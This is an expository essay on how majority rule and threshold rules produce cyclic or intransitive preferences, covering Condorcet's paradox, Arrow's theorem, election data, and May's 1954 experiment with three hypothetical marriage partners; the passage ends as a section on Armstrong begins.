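# Choice Rules That Produce Cycles: Majority Rule, Thresholds and the Rationality of Transitive Preference

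## Preference orderings and Condorcet's discovery that majorities can lack one

A preference ordering is a ranking of options from best to worst, possibly with ties. Decision theory, the study of how people choose and ought to choose, usually assumes that a rational person has one, so that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. But when options differ in several respects, a person who follows either of two sensible-looking rules can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. One rule is to prefer whichever option is better on more characteristics, such as price, size or comfort. The other is to ignore differences too small to matter. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have disagreed since the 1950s about whether such a person is making a mistake, and experimenters have tried to find out whether such people exist.

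The oldest case concerns elections. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, showed that one majority of voters can prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A.

Orderings became central to economics much later, around 1900. Before then, economists had mostly explained choice by how much pleasure each option would bring. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and he proposed using only comparisons that state which of two options is better, without stating by how much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) credits this argument with making preference a fundamental notion of the social sciences. The argument also made the structure of the comparisons very important, since a theory built on comparisons alone has little else to work with.

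### What makes a set of preferences an ordering

A woman at a breakfast counter can choose coffee, tea, juice or water. She strictly prefers coffee to tea, meaning that she chooses coffee as the better of the two. She is indifferent between tea and juice, meaning that she prefers neither. She also strictly prefers coffee to juice, and any of the three to water.

Logicians fold strict preference and indifference into one relation, "at least as good as". For her, coffee is at least as good as tea because she prefers it, and tea is at least as good as juice because the two tie. Her preferences form an ordering if this relation meets two conditions:

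- Completeness: of any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

Completeness can fail for ordinary reasons. In the encyclopedia's example, somebody may be unable to say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda, which is different from judging them equal. A cycle is a chain of strict preferences that returns to its start. The woman would have one if she preferred coffee to tea, tea to water and water to coffee. Cycles do not come from gaps in a person's preferences, because a person with a cycle has a firm view at every step.

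Luce and Raiffa's textbook *Games and Decisions* (1957) defines transitivity using paired comparisons. If a person's preferences are transitive, and they prefer A to B and B to C when comparing each pair, then they prefer A when comparing A and C. The definition covers three separate comparisons of two options and leaves open what the person would do if all three were available at once. This will matter later because some rules are for comparing two options and don't directly determine a choice among three.

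### What an ordering is good for

An ordering over finitely many options lets a theorist give every option a utility number, higher for the preferred option and equal for options that tie. One such number is the count of options that the option is at least as good as, including itself. If coffee ranks first, tea and juice tie for second, and water ranks last, then coffee gets 4, tea and juice get 3 each, and water gets 1.

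Transitivity is what makes the counting work. Suppose the woman strictly prefers A to B. Then A is at least as good as everything that B is at least as good as, so A's count is no lower than B's. A's count also includes A itself, which B's does not, so A's count is higher. If A and B tie, the same reasoning in both directions gives them equal counts. Only the order of the numbers means anything, and 100, 7, 7 and 2 would serve as well as 4, 3, 3 and 1. The connection also runs backwards: "greater than or equal to" is complete and transitive among numbers, so any preferences that fit a set of utility numbers form an ordering. (With infinitely many options an ordering may have no utility numbers at all. Gérard Debreu gave the standard counterexample in 1954.)

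An ordering also guarantees that every finite menu has a best option, meaning one at least as good as everything else on the menu. Coffee is best on the full menu. When the coffee runs out, tea and juice are both best, and the woman can take either.

For someone with complete preferences, this guarantee requires only the absence of cycles, which is a weaker condition than transitivity. If some finite menu had no best option, then by completeness, for each option on it there would be another that she strictly prefers. If she started from any option and kept moving to one she strictly preferred, she would eventually return to an option she had already left, because the menu is finite, and the steps in between would form a cycle. So without cycles, every finite menu has a best option. Conversely, the options in any cycle make up a menu with no best option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,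 citing the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, notes more generally that preferences can guide choice on much weaker conditions than transitivity.

Transitivity can fail mildly or severely. An example of the mild failure is a man who likes his coffee less sweet. He can taste the difference between one spoonful of sugar and two, but one and a half tastes the same to him as either. He is therefore indifferent between one and one and a half, and between one and a half and two, but prefers one to two, so his indifference is intransitive. No utility numbers fit his preferences, because giving tied cups equal numbers would make all three numbers equal. He can still choose well by taking the cup with one spoonful or the cup with one and a half, since he prefers no other cup to either.

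A cycle of strict preference again makes utility numbers impossible, because the number for A would have to exceed itself. It is worse because the person also lacks a best option, since whichever of the three he takes, he would rather have another.

| Preferences among A, B and C | Do utility numbers fit? | Is there a best option in every menu? |
|---|---|---|
| A over B, B over C, A over C | Yes | Yes |
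| A ties with B, B ties with C, A over C | No | Yes |
| A over B, B over C, C over A | No | No |

In an intermediate case, someone prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C. Their strict preference is then intransitive, but there is no cycle and A is still a best option. Many economists treat full transitivity as a requirement of rationality, which rules out all of these patterns. An argument that shows only that cycles are irrational would not show that the man with the sugar is irrational.

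### Three voters and three majorities

Condorcet published his discovery in his *Essai* on the application of analysis to the probability of majority decisions. Barnett, in *The French Connection*, counts 495 pages, including a 191-page preface, and notes that voting theory takes up only a small part of the book. Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda had already attacked the common belief that the candidate with the most first-place votes is always the one the electorate wants. A natural alternative is to compare the candidates two at a time and see which of each pair most voters prefer, but these majority preferences may not form a consistent ordering.

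The smallest example has three voters. Voter 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C, from best to worst. Voter 2 ranks them B, C, A, and voter 3 ranks them C, A, B. Each voter has an ordering without ties. The pairwise votes go as follows.

| Contest | Voter 1 (ABC) | Voter 2 (BCA) | Voter 3 (CAB) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | B | A | A wins, 2 to 1 |
| B against C | B | B | C | B wins, 2 to 1 |
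| C against A | A | C | C | C wins, 2 to 1 |

The majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, which is a cycle. A different pair of voters forms the majority each time. Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each voter wins two contests and loses one. No voter could win all three without having cyclic preferences.

Whichever candidate takes office, two voters out of three would prefer one particular rival. If the group decides by successive votes, the candidate who enters last always wins. For example, if A faces B first, A wins but then loses to C. Similarly, A wins if the first vote is between B and C, and B wins if it is between C and A. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, mention this among the reasons political scientists have worried about cycles, which in theory give a good deal of power to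 whoever controls the order of the votes.

The result drew intense debate in the years before the French Revolution, then was little known for nearly 150 years. The economists Duncan Black and Kenneth Arrow revived it around 1950, and Arrow extended it from majority rule to a wide class of methods for combining rankings.

### Majorities can produce any pattern

Majority preferences can be disorderly well beyond the case of three voters with rotated rankings, and the transitivity of the voters' own preferences puts no limit on that disorder. McGarvey (1953), in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes*, proved that voters with strict, transitive rankings can generate any pattern of pairwise preferences by majority vote. Whichever option is chosen to win each pair, some electorate of such voters will produce exactly those results.

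The proof uses two voters for each pair on the list. If X is to beat Y, one voter ranks X first and Y second, followed by all the other options in some order. The other voter ranks those other options first, in the reverse order, followed by X and then Y. Both voters prefer X to Y, which gives X a lead of two votes. They disagree on every other pair, so their votes on those pairs cancel. With two such voters for every pair on the list, each contest comes out as planned, by a margin of two.

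This method uses two voters for each pair of options, so m options require m(m − 1) voters, or 6 for three options and 90 for ten. In *What Majority Decisions Are Possible*, the mathematician Saharon Shelah calls the theorem a far-reaching extension of Condorcet's paradox and notes that Richard Stearns later needed only about m voters. In 1964, Paul Erdős and Leo Moser reduced the number further, to the order of m divided by its logarithm. So even a fairly small group can have majority preferences with any pattern of cycles. The proof also applies to rankings that don't come from people, as long as they are combined by majority rule.

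### How often majorities cycle

McGarvey's theorem shows which patterns are possible, but a possible pattern may be very rare. The simplest way to calculate how often a pattern would occur is to assume that each voter independently picks a ranking at random, with every ranking equally likely. Social choice theorists call this model "impartial culture".

With three voters and three candidates, the frequency of cycles can be counted by hand. Each voter can have any of six rankings, so there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible electorates. For A to beat B, B to beat C and C to beat A, each winner needs at least two votes, so the cycle requires at least six. A voter with a ranking can contribute at most two, because agreeing with all three results would make that voter's own preferences cyclic. Each voter must therefore contribute exactly two, and each contest must end 2 to 1. This happens only when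 one voter has each of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, which can be assigned to the three voters in six ways. The opposite cycle also occurs in six electorates, so 12 of the 216 electorates, or 5.56%, produce a cycle.

The frequency rises with the number of voters, but not by much. It is 8.69% with 101 voters, and it tends to 8.77% as the electorate grows. An exact formula for the limit has been available since the 1950s; Caizergues, Durand and colleagues (2025), in *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates*, credit Georges Guilbaud with it in 1952, along with two later papers. The chance of a cycle is

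1/4 − (3/2π) · arcsin(1/3) ≈ 0.0877.

The 1/4 is the probability of a cycle if the three contests were independent coin tosses, since two of the eight possible sets of results are cycles. The subtracted term arises because each voter's ranking is transitive. Among the three rankings that place A above B, only ABC also places B above C, so a voter who supports one link of the cycle is likely to oppose the next. Transitivity therefore makes cycles about two thirds less frequent than they would be with coin tosses.

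Cycles become more common as the number of candidates grows. In simulations of the same model with 25 voters, they occur in 8.4% of elections with three candidates, 24.2% with five and 47.5% with ten.

Real elections usually have a Condorcet winner, a candidate who beats every rival one against one. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) examined elections in which voters ranked the candidates, and found a Condorcet winner in 536 of 538 American elections, 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections and all 328 Australian ones. In total, 16 of the 1,936 elections, or less than 1%, had no Condorcet winner.

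Both American exceptions were close. In a 2021 Minneapolis city council race with roughly 10,000 voters, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. If eight of the voters who ranked Worlobah above Arab had ranked them in the opposite order, there would have been no cycle. In a 2022 Oakland school board election, the margins were 557, 299 and 46.

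Small groups are less likely to have a Condorcet winner. Todd and Volić also examined 22,309 online polls, of which only 73.6% had one. These polls had more options and fewer voters than public elections, with an average of nine options and 33 ballots among those with a Condorcet winner. A tie between two options can also leave a poll without a Condorcet winner, so not all of the remaining polls contain a cycle. Andrew Myers, who runs the polling service, looked for cycles in an earlier and smaller set of its polls and found them in 17% of polls with at least ten votes, but in only 1.2% of those with at least 300.

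Few countries use ranked ballots, so Barbaro and Kurella used surveys taken after national elections in 59 countries, in which respondents scored the main parties or candidates on an 11-point scale from dislike to like. They converted the scores into rankings and ran every pairwise contest in 253 elections. None of the 212 parliamentary elections had a cycle that left it without a winner. One of the 41 presidential elections did, in Peru in 2011, but the cycle disappeared when they weighted the respondents to correct for groups that the survey had under-represented. They also checked every set of three parties or candidates in the data and found a cycle in five of the 8,099 sets, or 0.06%, compared with nearly 9% for random rankings.

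Earlier work was less conclusive. A tally of 37 studies found 25 cycles in 265 elections of all sizes, or 9.4%. That figure is probably too high, since researchers who find a cycle have more reason to write about it. The earlier review *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet’s paradox* describes opinions ranging from "very relevant" to "practically irrelevant". The newer evidence strongly supports the latter view, at least for large electorates.

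The reason seems to be that voters' rankings are far from random. Suppose that three parties stand on a line from left to right and that no voter ranks the middle party last. Then anyone who prefers the left party to the middle one must rank the right party last, and so also prefers left to right. If a majority prefers left to middle, that majority also prefers left to right, so there can be no cycle in which left beats middle, middle beats right and right beats left. The same argument with left and right swapped rules out the opposite cycle. Black had shown in 1948 that preferences of this shape guarantee a Condorcet winner. The three-voter example fails the condition whichever candidate is in the middle, because each candidate comes last on some voter's list.

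Real voters meet the condition only approximately, but that appears to be enough to prevent cycles. In the survey from the 2017 Dutch election, fewer than 20% of respondents ranked the centre-left D66 below both the conservative VVD and the green GroenLinks. D66 narrowly beat the VVD, by 342 to 327, and the VVD narrowly beat GroenLinks, by 376 to 368. A cycle would have required either GroenLinks to overturn D66's majority over it, which was also narrow, or both of the other results to flip. Only voters who rank GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 last favour both of those reversals, and they made up about 5% of the sample. To see how far the results depended on who was sampled, Barbaro and Kurella redrew every election's respondents at random 10,000 times. Cycles appeared in a noteworthy share of the redrawn samples in only two of the 212 parliamentary elections, Peru in 2011 and Iceland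 in 2003. Several narrow margins therefore do not by themselves put an electorate close to a cycle.

### Why nobody blamed the voters

Some scholars have called majority cycles anarchic and even pathological. Others have defended them as a protection for minorities, presumably because a group that loses one vote can hope to join the majority in the next. Neither camp has concluded from a cycle that any voter was irrational, and it is fairly clear why. Every voter in the example has an ordering, and so could assign utilities to the candidates and pick a best one from any list. The cycle exists only in the totals, and no voter holds all three opinions that make it up. None of these voters is therefore open to the usual complaint against cyclic preferences, that a trader could exploit whoever has them.

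The election data could not have revealed voters with cyclic preferences, because both methods of collecting it impose an ordering on each voter. A ranked ballot makes the voter list the candidates in order, and scores on an 11-point scale work as utility numbers, which also order the candidates. The rarity of cycles in elections is therefore no evidence about how often individuals have cyclic preferences. Measuring that would require asking people about each pair of candidates separately.

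Condorcet explained cycles by error. He treated a vote as a judgement about which candidate really was the best, and a judgement can be wrong. On that view, three majority verdicts that form a cycle cannot all be true. In a passage that the Mathematical Association of America has published in English, he writes that such "contradictory systems" cannot arise "without indicating uncertainty in [the] opinions" of the voters, and he spent several pages on how to identify the candidate most likely to be the best when they do. An uncertain voter may be mistaken without being incoherent. But if a single voter's own preferences formed a cycle, Condorcet thought that the vote contradicted itself and that the count would have to leave it out.

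## 1951–1954: one person applying majority rule to characteristics

In Condorcet's example, the group's preferences form a cycle even though no individual voter's do. A single person's preferences could also form a cycle if she always preferred the option that was better in more respects, counting each characteristic as one vote.

Kenneth May, a mathematician at Carleton College in Minnesota, thought people might really choose this way. He had worked on the theory of majority decisions since the late 1940s and was among the first to review the book in which Arrow extended Condorcet's result. In December 1952 he told a meeting of the Econometric Society in Chicago that he had found college students with cyclic preferences.

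### Arrow's theorem with characteristics in place of voters

A natural response to a majority cycle is to look for a better way of combining the voters' orderings. In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), Arrow showed that most of this search is hopeless. He asked for a procedure with the following properties:

- It works for every possible combination of voters' orderings.
- It always produces an ordering for the group.
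- If every voter strictly prefers A to B, the group does too.
- The group's ranking of A against B depends only on how each voter ranks A against B, and not on what anybody thinks of C. Arrow called this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- No voter is a dictator, whose strict preferences always become the group's whatever the others want.

Arrow proved that with at least two voters and three options, no procedure has all five properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* calls this result startling because the properties look quite reasonable. Majority rule has every property except the second.

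Arrow's theorem applies to orderings by characteristics as well as orderings by voters. Suppose a woman is choosing a flat and looks only at how the flats rank on rent, size and location. She wants a rule that covers every combination of rankings and ranks one flat above another if it is better in every respect. The rule must also compare two flats without regard to a third, and it must not let one characteristic settle every comparison. By the theorem, no such rule always gives her an ordering.

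The proof is short if there are only two characteristics, say rent and size, and three flats with no ties on either. Suppose her rule has all the required properties, and the flats rank A, B, C on rent and B, C, A on size. B is better than C on both, so she prefers B to C. A is better than B on rent but worse on size, so her rule could favour either. Suppose it makes A at least as good as B. By transitivity she prefers A to C, although A is better only on rent. Since her comparison of two flats can depend only on which is better on each characteristic, she must prefer A to C whenever A is better on rent and C on size.

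Rent has now won one conflict, and two further steps extend the victory to all the others.

- Let the flats rank A, C, B on rent and C, B, A on size. She prefers A to C, as just shown, and C to B because C is better in both respects. So she prefers A to B, although A is better only on rent.
- Let them rank B, A, C on rent and C, B, A on size. She prefers B to A because B is better in both respects, and A to C as before. So she prefers B to C, although B is better only on rent.

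Repeating these steps with the letters exchanged covers every pair, so rent decides every conflict. If her rule had put B above A at the start, size would have decided every conflict by the same reasoning. Either way, one characteristic is a dictator. The proof for more characteristics is longer but similar.

In one person's choices, a dictatorial characteristic is much less troubling than a dictator is in politics. A tenant who always takes the cheapest flat, and considers size only when two rents are equal, may be choosing unwisely, but her preferences form an ordering and she wrongs nobody by ignoring location.

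### May's three spouses

In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954), May predicted that preferences would form cycles wherever people base them on many criteria. He tested this by describing three hypothetical marriage partners to 62 students, presumably at Carleton. Bar-Hillel and Margalit, in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* (1988), give the descriptions as follows.

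| Candidate | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| B | Intelligent | Very good looking | Poor |
| C | Fairly intelligent | Good looking | Rich |

The table has the same structure as Condorcet's election, with the three characteristics in place of the voters. A is better than B on intelligence and wealth, B is better than C on intelligence and looks, and C is better than A on looks and wealth.

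Moscati (2004), in *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory*, describes the procedure as simple and rather informal. The students saw the candidates only in pairs, at different times, and had to choose one from each pair. They could not answer that they were indifferent.

Seventeen students, or 27%, gave cyclic answers. All 17 chose A over B, B over C and C over A, the cycle that majority rule predicts. The other 45 gave transitive answers, and 21 of these ranked the candidates from most to least intelligent.

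May concluded that the 17 had chosen whichever candidate was better on two of the three criteria. He also concluded that in many economic situations utility theory cannot reflect people's preferences "even to an approximation". He pointed out that a basket of groceries also has many characteristics, and that shoppers may rank baskets by conflicting criteria. He thought economists should stop asking whether preferences are transitive and ask when they are not. But his data do not support such a broad claim about utility theory, since nearly three quarters of the students gave answers consistent with it, even though he had designed the problem to produce cycles.

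### Could chance explain the answers?

The number of cyclic answers is weak evidence by itself, because coin-tossing would produce about as many. If a student tossed a coin for each of the three pairs, eight sets of answers would be equally likely, and two of the eight are cycles. Sixty-two such students would give 15.5 cyclic answers on average, and May found 17.

The direction of the cycles is much stronger evidence that the students were not answering at random. All 17 went the way May had predicted. If the students had been tossing coins, each cycle would have been equally likely to go either way. The chance of all 17 going the same way would then have been 1 in 2¹⁶, or 1 in 65,536, and the chance of all 17 going the way May predicted would have been half that.

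This does not establish that they used majority rule. A student might instead choose between each pair by whichever single characteristic catches her attention at the time, without counting how many favor each option. If each of the three characteristics is equally likely to do so, she picks the majority winner two times out of three. She then gives the predicted cycle with probability (2/3)³, or 8/27, and the opposite cycle with probability 1/27. Sixty-two such students would give about 18 cycles in the predicted direction and about two in the other, close to what May found. The chance of none in the other direction is about 10%.

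Her preferences are transitive at every moment because she always follows a single ranking, but that ranking changes between questions. Shifting attention alone would produce only about nine answers in order of intelligence, and May recorded 21, so some of his students were evidently more consistent than this. His figures would be fairly well explained if some students always went by intelligence and the others followed whatever caught their attention, without anyone applying majority rule.

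Asking the same questions again would help to separate the two explanations. Someone who applies majority rule should repeat her cycle every time, while someone whose attention shifts should give it less than a third of the time. Arnold Rose, a sociologist at the University of Minnesota, repeated his questions in a study published in 1957. According to Moscati, 74 students judged which crime was more serious in every pair from a list of 13, and did so again two months later. Only three students gave no cyclic answers, but more than 90% of the cycles in the first round did not recur in the second. Rose attributed these to carelessness. However, he had not described the crimes by conflicting characteristics, so his students had less reason than May's to count characteristics.

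The lack of an indifference option is a more serious problem for May. Several economists blamed it for the cycles. The psychiatrist J. M. Davis repeated the experiment in 1958 and interpreted the cycles as partly random choices between candidates whom the subjects found equally attractive. Random choice cannot explain why all of May's cycles went the same way. But a student who found the three candidates equally attractive but had to name one might have broken the tie by counting characteristics. Bar-Hillel and Margalit list tie-breaking as one of majority rule's attractions. Such a student would give May's cycle every time without strictly preferring any candidate, so the cycle would not be one of strict preferences.

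Most economists who cited the experiment over the next two decades took it to show that preferences can be intransitive. But Hendrik Houthakker, in an influential 1961 survey of consumption theory, called the results "encouraging" for the assumption of transitivity.

### How many characteristics does a cycle need?

Majority rule cannot produce a cycle with only two characteristics. One option beats another only if it is better on both, or better on one and equal on the other, so the winner is never worse on either. Each step around a cycle would therefore bring a gain on at least one characteristic and a loss on neither. The last option would then have to be better than the first, which is impossible because a cycle ends at the option where it began.

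Majority rule can still violate transitivity with two characteristics, though more mildly. In the earlier example, the flats ranked A, B, C on rent and B, C, A on size. Majority rule puts B above C and makes A tie with both, so indifference is intransitive. However, A and B are both best options.

This difference helps explain an apparent conflict at the Chicago meeting. In the same session as May, the economist Andreas Papandreou, later prime minister of Greece, reported an experiment in which he found no evidence against transitivity. He had asked 18 students to choose between bundles of four tickets to two kinds of event, for example three to basketball games and one to a symphony concert, or two to each. In the published version he could not reject transitivity in at least 704 of 810 cases. Moscati points out that the two men tested different conditions, since Papandreou's concerned how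 often a student chose each bundle. Their options also differed, because Papandreou's bundles varied only in the number of tickets of each kind. A student who preferred more tickets of both kinds and applied majority rule would have found every pair tied, so the experiment could not have revealed the cycles May was looking for.

Three characteristics are enough for a cycle, as in May's example of the spouses. Requiring more than a bare majority still allows cycles if there are enough options. Suppose a person prefers one option to another only if it is better on at least q of n characteristics, where q is more than half of n but less than n. A short count gives the minimum number of options needed for a cycle.

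A cycle of m options has m steps, each from one option to another that it beats. On any single characteristic, at least one of these steps must fail, because otherwise the first option would be better than itself on that characteristic. With n characteristics there are therefore at least n failures in total. Each step can tolerate at most n − q failures, so the m steps together can tolerate at most m(n − q). A cycle is therefore possible only if m(n − q) is at least n, that is, if

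m ≥ n/(n − q).

This number of options is also enough to produce a cycle. Suppose the options are arranged in a circle in which each should beat the next. Each characteristic can be assigned to one step of the circle, with no more than n − q characteristics on any step, because m(n − q) is at least n. If a characteristic is assigned to the step from X to Y, then Y is ranked best on it, followed by the others in order round the circle, with X last. On that characteristic, every option except X beats the next. Each step therefore fails on at most n − q characteristics, so each option beats the next on at least q. The game theorist Kenjiro Nakamura published a more general result about voting rules in 1979.

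With twelve characteristics, the condition gives these figures.

| Characteristics on which an option must be better | Fewest options that can form a cycle |
|---|---|
| 7 or 8 of 12 | 3 |
| 9 of 12 | 4 |
| 10 of 12 | 6 |
| 11 of 12 | 12 |
| All 12 | No number is enough |

Bar-Hillel and Margalit think most people would find it "enormously tempting" to conclude that an option is better if it is ahead on eleven of twelve equally important characteristics. Yet twelve options can form a cycle under this rule. Suppose the options rank in order from 1 to 12 on the first characteristic, and on each later characteristic the option that was first moves to last place. The second characteristic, for example, ranks option 2 first and option 1 last. Option 1 then beats option 2 on every characteristic but the second, option 2 beats option 3 on every characteristic but the third, and so on, until option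 12 beats option 1 on every characteristic but the first.

Moving from option 2 to option 1 gains one place on eleven characteristics but drops from first place to last on the second characteristic. Under majority rule, this counts as eleven improvements and one loss, regardless of the size of the loss.

Twelve options are very unlikely to be arranged this neatly. Three options with three characteristics are more realistic, and if all rankings were equally likely, they would form a cycle in 12 of 216 cases, or 5.6%, the same as for three voters. Cycles are probably more common among the options people actually choose between. No one will rent a flat that is smaller, more expensive and in a worse location than another until its rent falls, so most flats on offer have some advantage over each of the others. In 102 of the 216 cases, no option is worse than another in all three respects. (If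 the order on the first characteristic is A, B, C, then 17 of the 36 combinations of orders on the other two reverse every pair at least once. The same is true for each of the six possible first orders, and 6 × 17 = 102.) All 12 cycles are among these 102 cases, so the chance of a cycle within them is 11.8%.

### Large gains and small losses

The main objection to choosing by majority rule is that a person usually knows more than how the options rank on each characteristic. She can see that one candidate is much richer than another and only slightly less good looking, and can decide that the money matters more. Suppose one of May's students rated the three candidates out of ten on each characteristic, with a point worth the same to her on all of them.

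| Candidate | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 7 | 18 |
| B | 7 | 9 | 1 | 17 |
| C | 5 | 7 | 9 | 21 |

The rankings are the same as May's, so majority rule gives the same cycle. The totals rank C first, then A, then B, which reverses one step of the cycle, the preference for B over C. B is ahead of C by two points on intelligence and two on looks, so B wins the majority count two to one, but C is ahead by eight points on wealth.

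Arrow's theorem does not rule out adding points, because it covers only procedures that use rankings alone. Adding points works for every combination of scores, and it ranks a candidate who is better in every respect above the other. The comparison between two candidates does not depend on a third, and no single characteristic always decides the result.

Arrow confined himself to voters' rankings because, like Pareto, he thought economists had no meaningful way to measure satisfaction, and because he denied that one voter's satisfaction could meaningfully be compared with another's. But a woman deciding whether to accept a poorer husband for his looks has to compare only her own gains and losses, which people do whenever they pay more for something better.

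Giving the characteristics unequal weights does little to prevent cycles if the rule still ignores the sizes of the differences. If intelligence counts for 40%, looks for 35% and wealth for 25%, any two of them still outweigh the third, and May's candidates form the same cycle. If one characteristic counts for more than half, the cycle disappears, but that characteristic alone then decides every choice between candidates who differ on it. Bar-Hillel and Margalit class majority rule as a special case of an additive difference rule, which evaluates the difference on each characteristic and adds the results. Majority rule gives every difference the same value, however large it is.

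May's own results suggest that most people do not find majority rule compelling. The 45 students with transitive answers apparently either cared about one characteristic above all or weighed the characteristics against each other. Bar-Hillel and Margalit add that people are more inclined to make such trade-offs once they notice they are in a cycle and want to get out of it. This is a good reason to doubt that such a cycle represents what somebody thinks on reflection.

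### When there is nothing to weigh

The objection loses its force when a person knows only the rankings. Bar-Hillel and Margalit imagine a buyer who knows nothing about the personal computer market and relies on several consumer magazines. If most of the magazines prefer one model to another, following the majority is at least a reasonable policy. But the majority preferences may form a cycle even if each magazine ranks the models in order. The buyer can't resolve the cycle by thinking harder about trade-offs, because the rankings don't show how much better one model is than another.

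She could instead average each model's position in the magazines' rankings, which always gives an ordering but violates Arrow's independence condition. Suppose three magazines rank the models X, Y, Z and two rank them Y, Z, X. X's average position is 1.8 and Y's is 1.6, so Y comes out ahead. If Z is withdrawn from the market, X's average becomes 1.4 and Y's stays at 1.6, so X comes out ahead, even though no magazine has changed its ranking of X against Y and every magazine ranked Z below Y.

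This may be quite sensible for an individual, even though it looks arbitrary. Two magazines placed Z between Y and X, which is some evidence that they thought Y much better than X. The other three placed nothing between X and Y. A buyer who has only the rankings but wants to know how large the differences are can use Z as a rough measure, which makes Z relevant to comparing X with Y. The independence condition is therefore much less compelling to someone who treats rankings as evidence about the size of differences than to someone who treats them as all there is to know.

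People comparing language models have measurements but no settled way to trade them off, since nobody has established how many seconds of waiting a gain in accuracy is worth. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) treated performance metrics as voters and models as candidates, using published results for 23 models on 57 subjects. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length of answer, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and length. The count ignored the size of these differences. GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 by being 0.08 seconds faster and 0.17 bytes briefer, although its accuracy was only 0.40, compared with 0.65 for GPT-4. By searching through sets of three metrics, they found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects, which shows that cycles are easy to find in these data but not how often a typical comparison would produce one. Averaging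 the ranks avoided cycles, but in 44 subjects adding a model could reverse the order of two others.

A person may know exactly how kind and how clever two people are and still have no idea how much cleverness would make up for a given lack of kindness. *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?* (Kavka 1991) examined the common assumption that individual choice raises fewer problems than collective choice, and in particular that an individual's choices accurately reflect underlying preferences or values. If a woman has an underlying value for each candidate, majority rule can only misreport it. But if nothing determines how the candidates' characteristics trade off for her, she has no correct ordering for the rule to distort.

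She could still avoid a cycle by preferring one option to another only when it was at least as good in every respect and better in some, and otherwise having no preference. But she could then seldom compare two options. If the rankings are random and have no ties, one of two options is better on all three characteristics a quarter of the time, but on all twelve characteristics only once in 2,048 pairs. None of May's three candidates is better than another in every respect, so she could rank none of them. If she has to choose anyway, counting characteristics gives her a reason she can state, which may be useful to a committee member or a manager who has to justify the decision.

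Bar-Hillel and Margalit also defend simple rules as approximations, like rounding in arithmetic. Working out a value for every option takes effort, and a shortcut is sensible if the effort it saves outweighs the harm from its errors. They suggest that the errors may affect only options that are nearly equal in value. This is often too generous to majority rule, which ignores the sizes of differences and so can make large errors. In the example with points, it ranked B, the worst candidate, above C, the best.

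### Where the analogy with voters breaks down

Majority rule is appealing in elections partly because it treats voters equally, which voters are entitled to and characteristics are not. Bar-Hillel and Margalit separate the question of who is entitled to equal treatment from the question of how many people decide. They describe a benevolent dictator who wants to give his subjects whatever they would have chosen together. Although he decides alone, majority rule seems as appropriate as it would be in a vote, because he is trying to imitate one. In the opposite case, a panel of doctors chooses a treatment for one patient. Several people decide, but only the patient's welfare matters, so perhaps their choice should meet the standards for an individual's choice. May's students were each choosing a spouse for themselves, and fairness gave them no reason to let wealth count as much as intelligence.

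In *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences*, Nurmi defends majority rule for individuals without appealing to fairness. He considers someone comparing three universities on research, teaching and outside impact, where the three rankings form Condorcet's pattern. He argues that if the criteria are about equally important, it is natural to prefer whichever of two universities is ahead on more of them, and that the resulting cycle is "not at all irrational".

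But equal importance does not by itself justify counting characteristics. In the example above, a point was worth the same on every characteristic, and the totals still gave an ordering. Nurmi must also assume that the sizes of the differences are unknown, or that there is no basis for deciding how to compare them.

Counting also requires a fixed list of characteristics, and there is often more than one reasonable way to draw it up. Suppose one of May's students treats wealth as two characteristics, income and savings, and the candidates rank the same way on both. A now beats B by three to one, C beats A by three to one, and B and C tie at two each. The cycle is gone and C is a best option, although nothing about the candidates has changed.

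Another of Nurmi's examples leads to a similar difficulty with only two options. A voter compares candidates X and Y on five criteria, such as experience and negotiating skill, in each of three policy areas.

| Criterion | Foreign policy | Social policy | Education | Better in more areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education relevant to the area | X | X | Y | X |
| Political experience | X | Y | X | X |
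| Negotiating skill | Y | X | X | X |
| Expertise | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Network of collaborators | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| **Better on more criteria** | Y | Y | Y | |

If the voter decides which candidate is better on each criterion and counts the criteria, X wins by three to two. If she instead decides which candidate is better in each area and counts the areas, Y wins by three to nil. Nurmi concludes that she may reasonably have no settled preference between the two. The example shows more directly that majority rule gives no definite result until somebody has decided what to count. An election avoids this problem because the electoral roll settles who the voters are before anyone votes.

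## 1939–1958: differences too small to notice

Majority rule counts a trivial advantage as much as a large one. An obvious remedy is to prefer one option to another only when the difference is large enough to matter. This rule conflicts with transitivity even when the options differ in only one respect, but the conflict is milder because in that case the rule makes indifference intransitive without producing a cycle.

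The English economist Wallace Armstrong argued for intransitive indifference in a series of articles between 1939 and 1958. He had specialised in psychology in his last year as a student at Cambridge and then taught anthropology there. *Um desenvolvimento desviante na teoria da escolha* (Aggio, 2025) traces his argument to that training.

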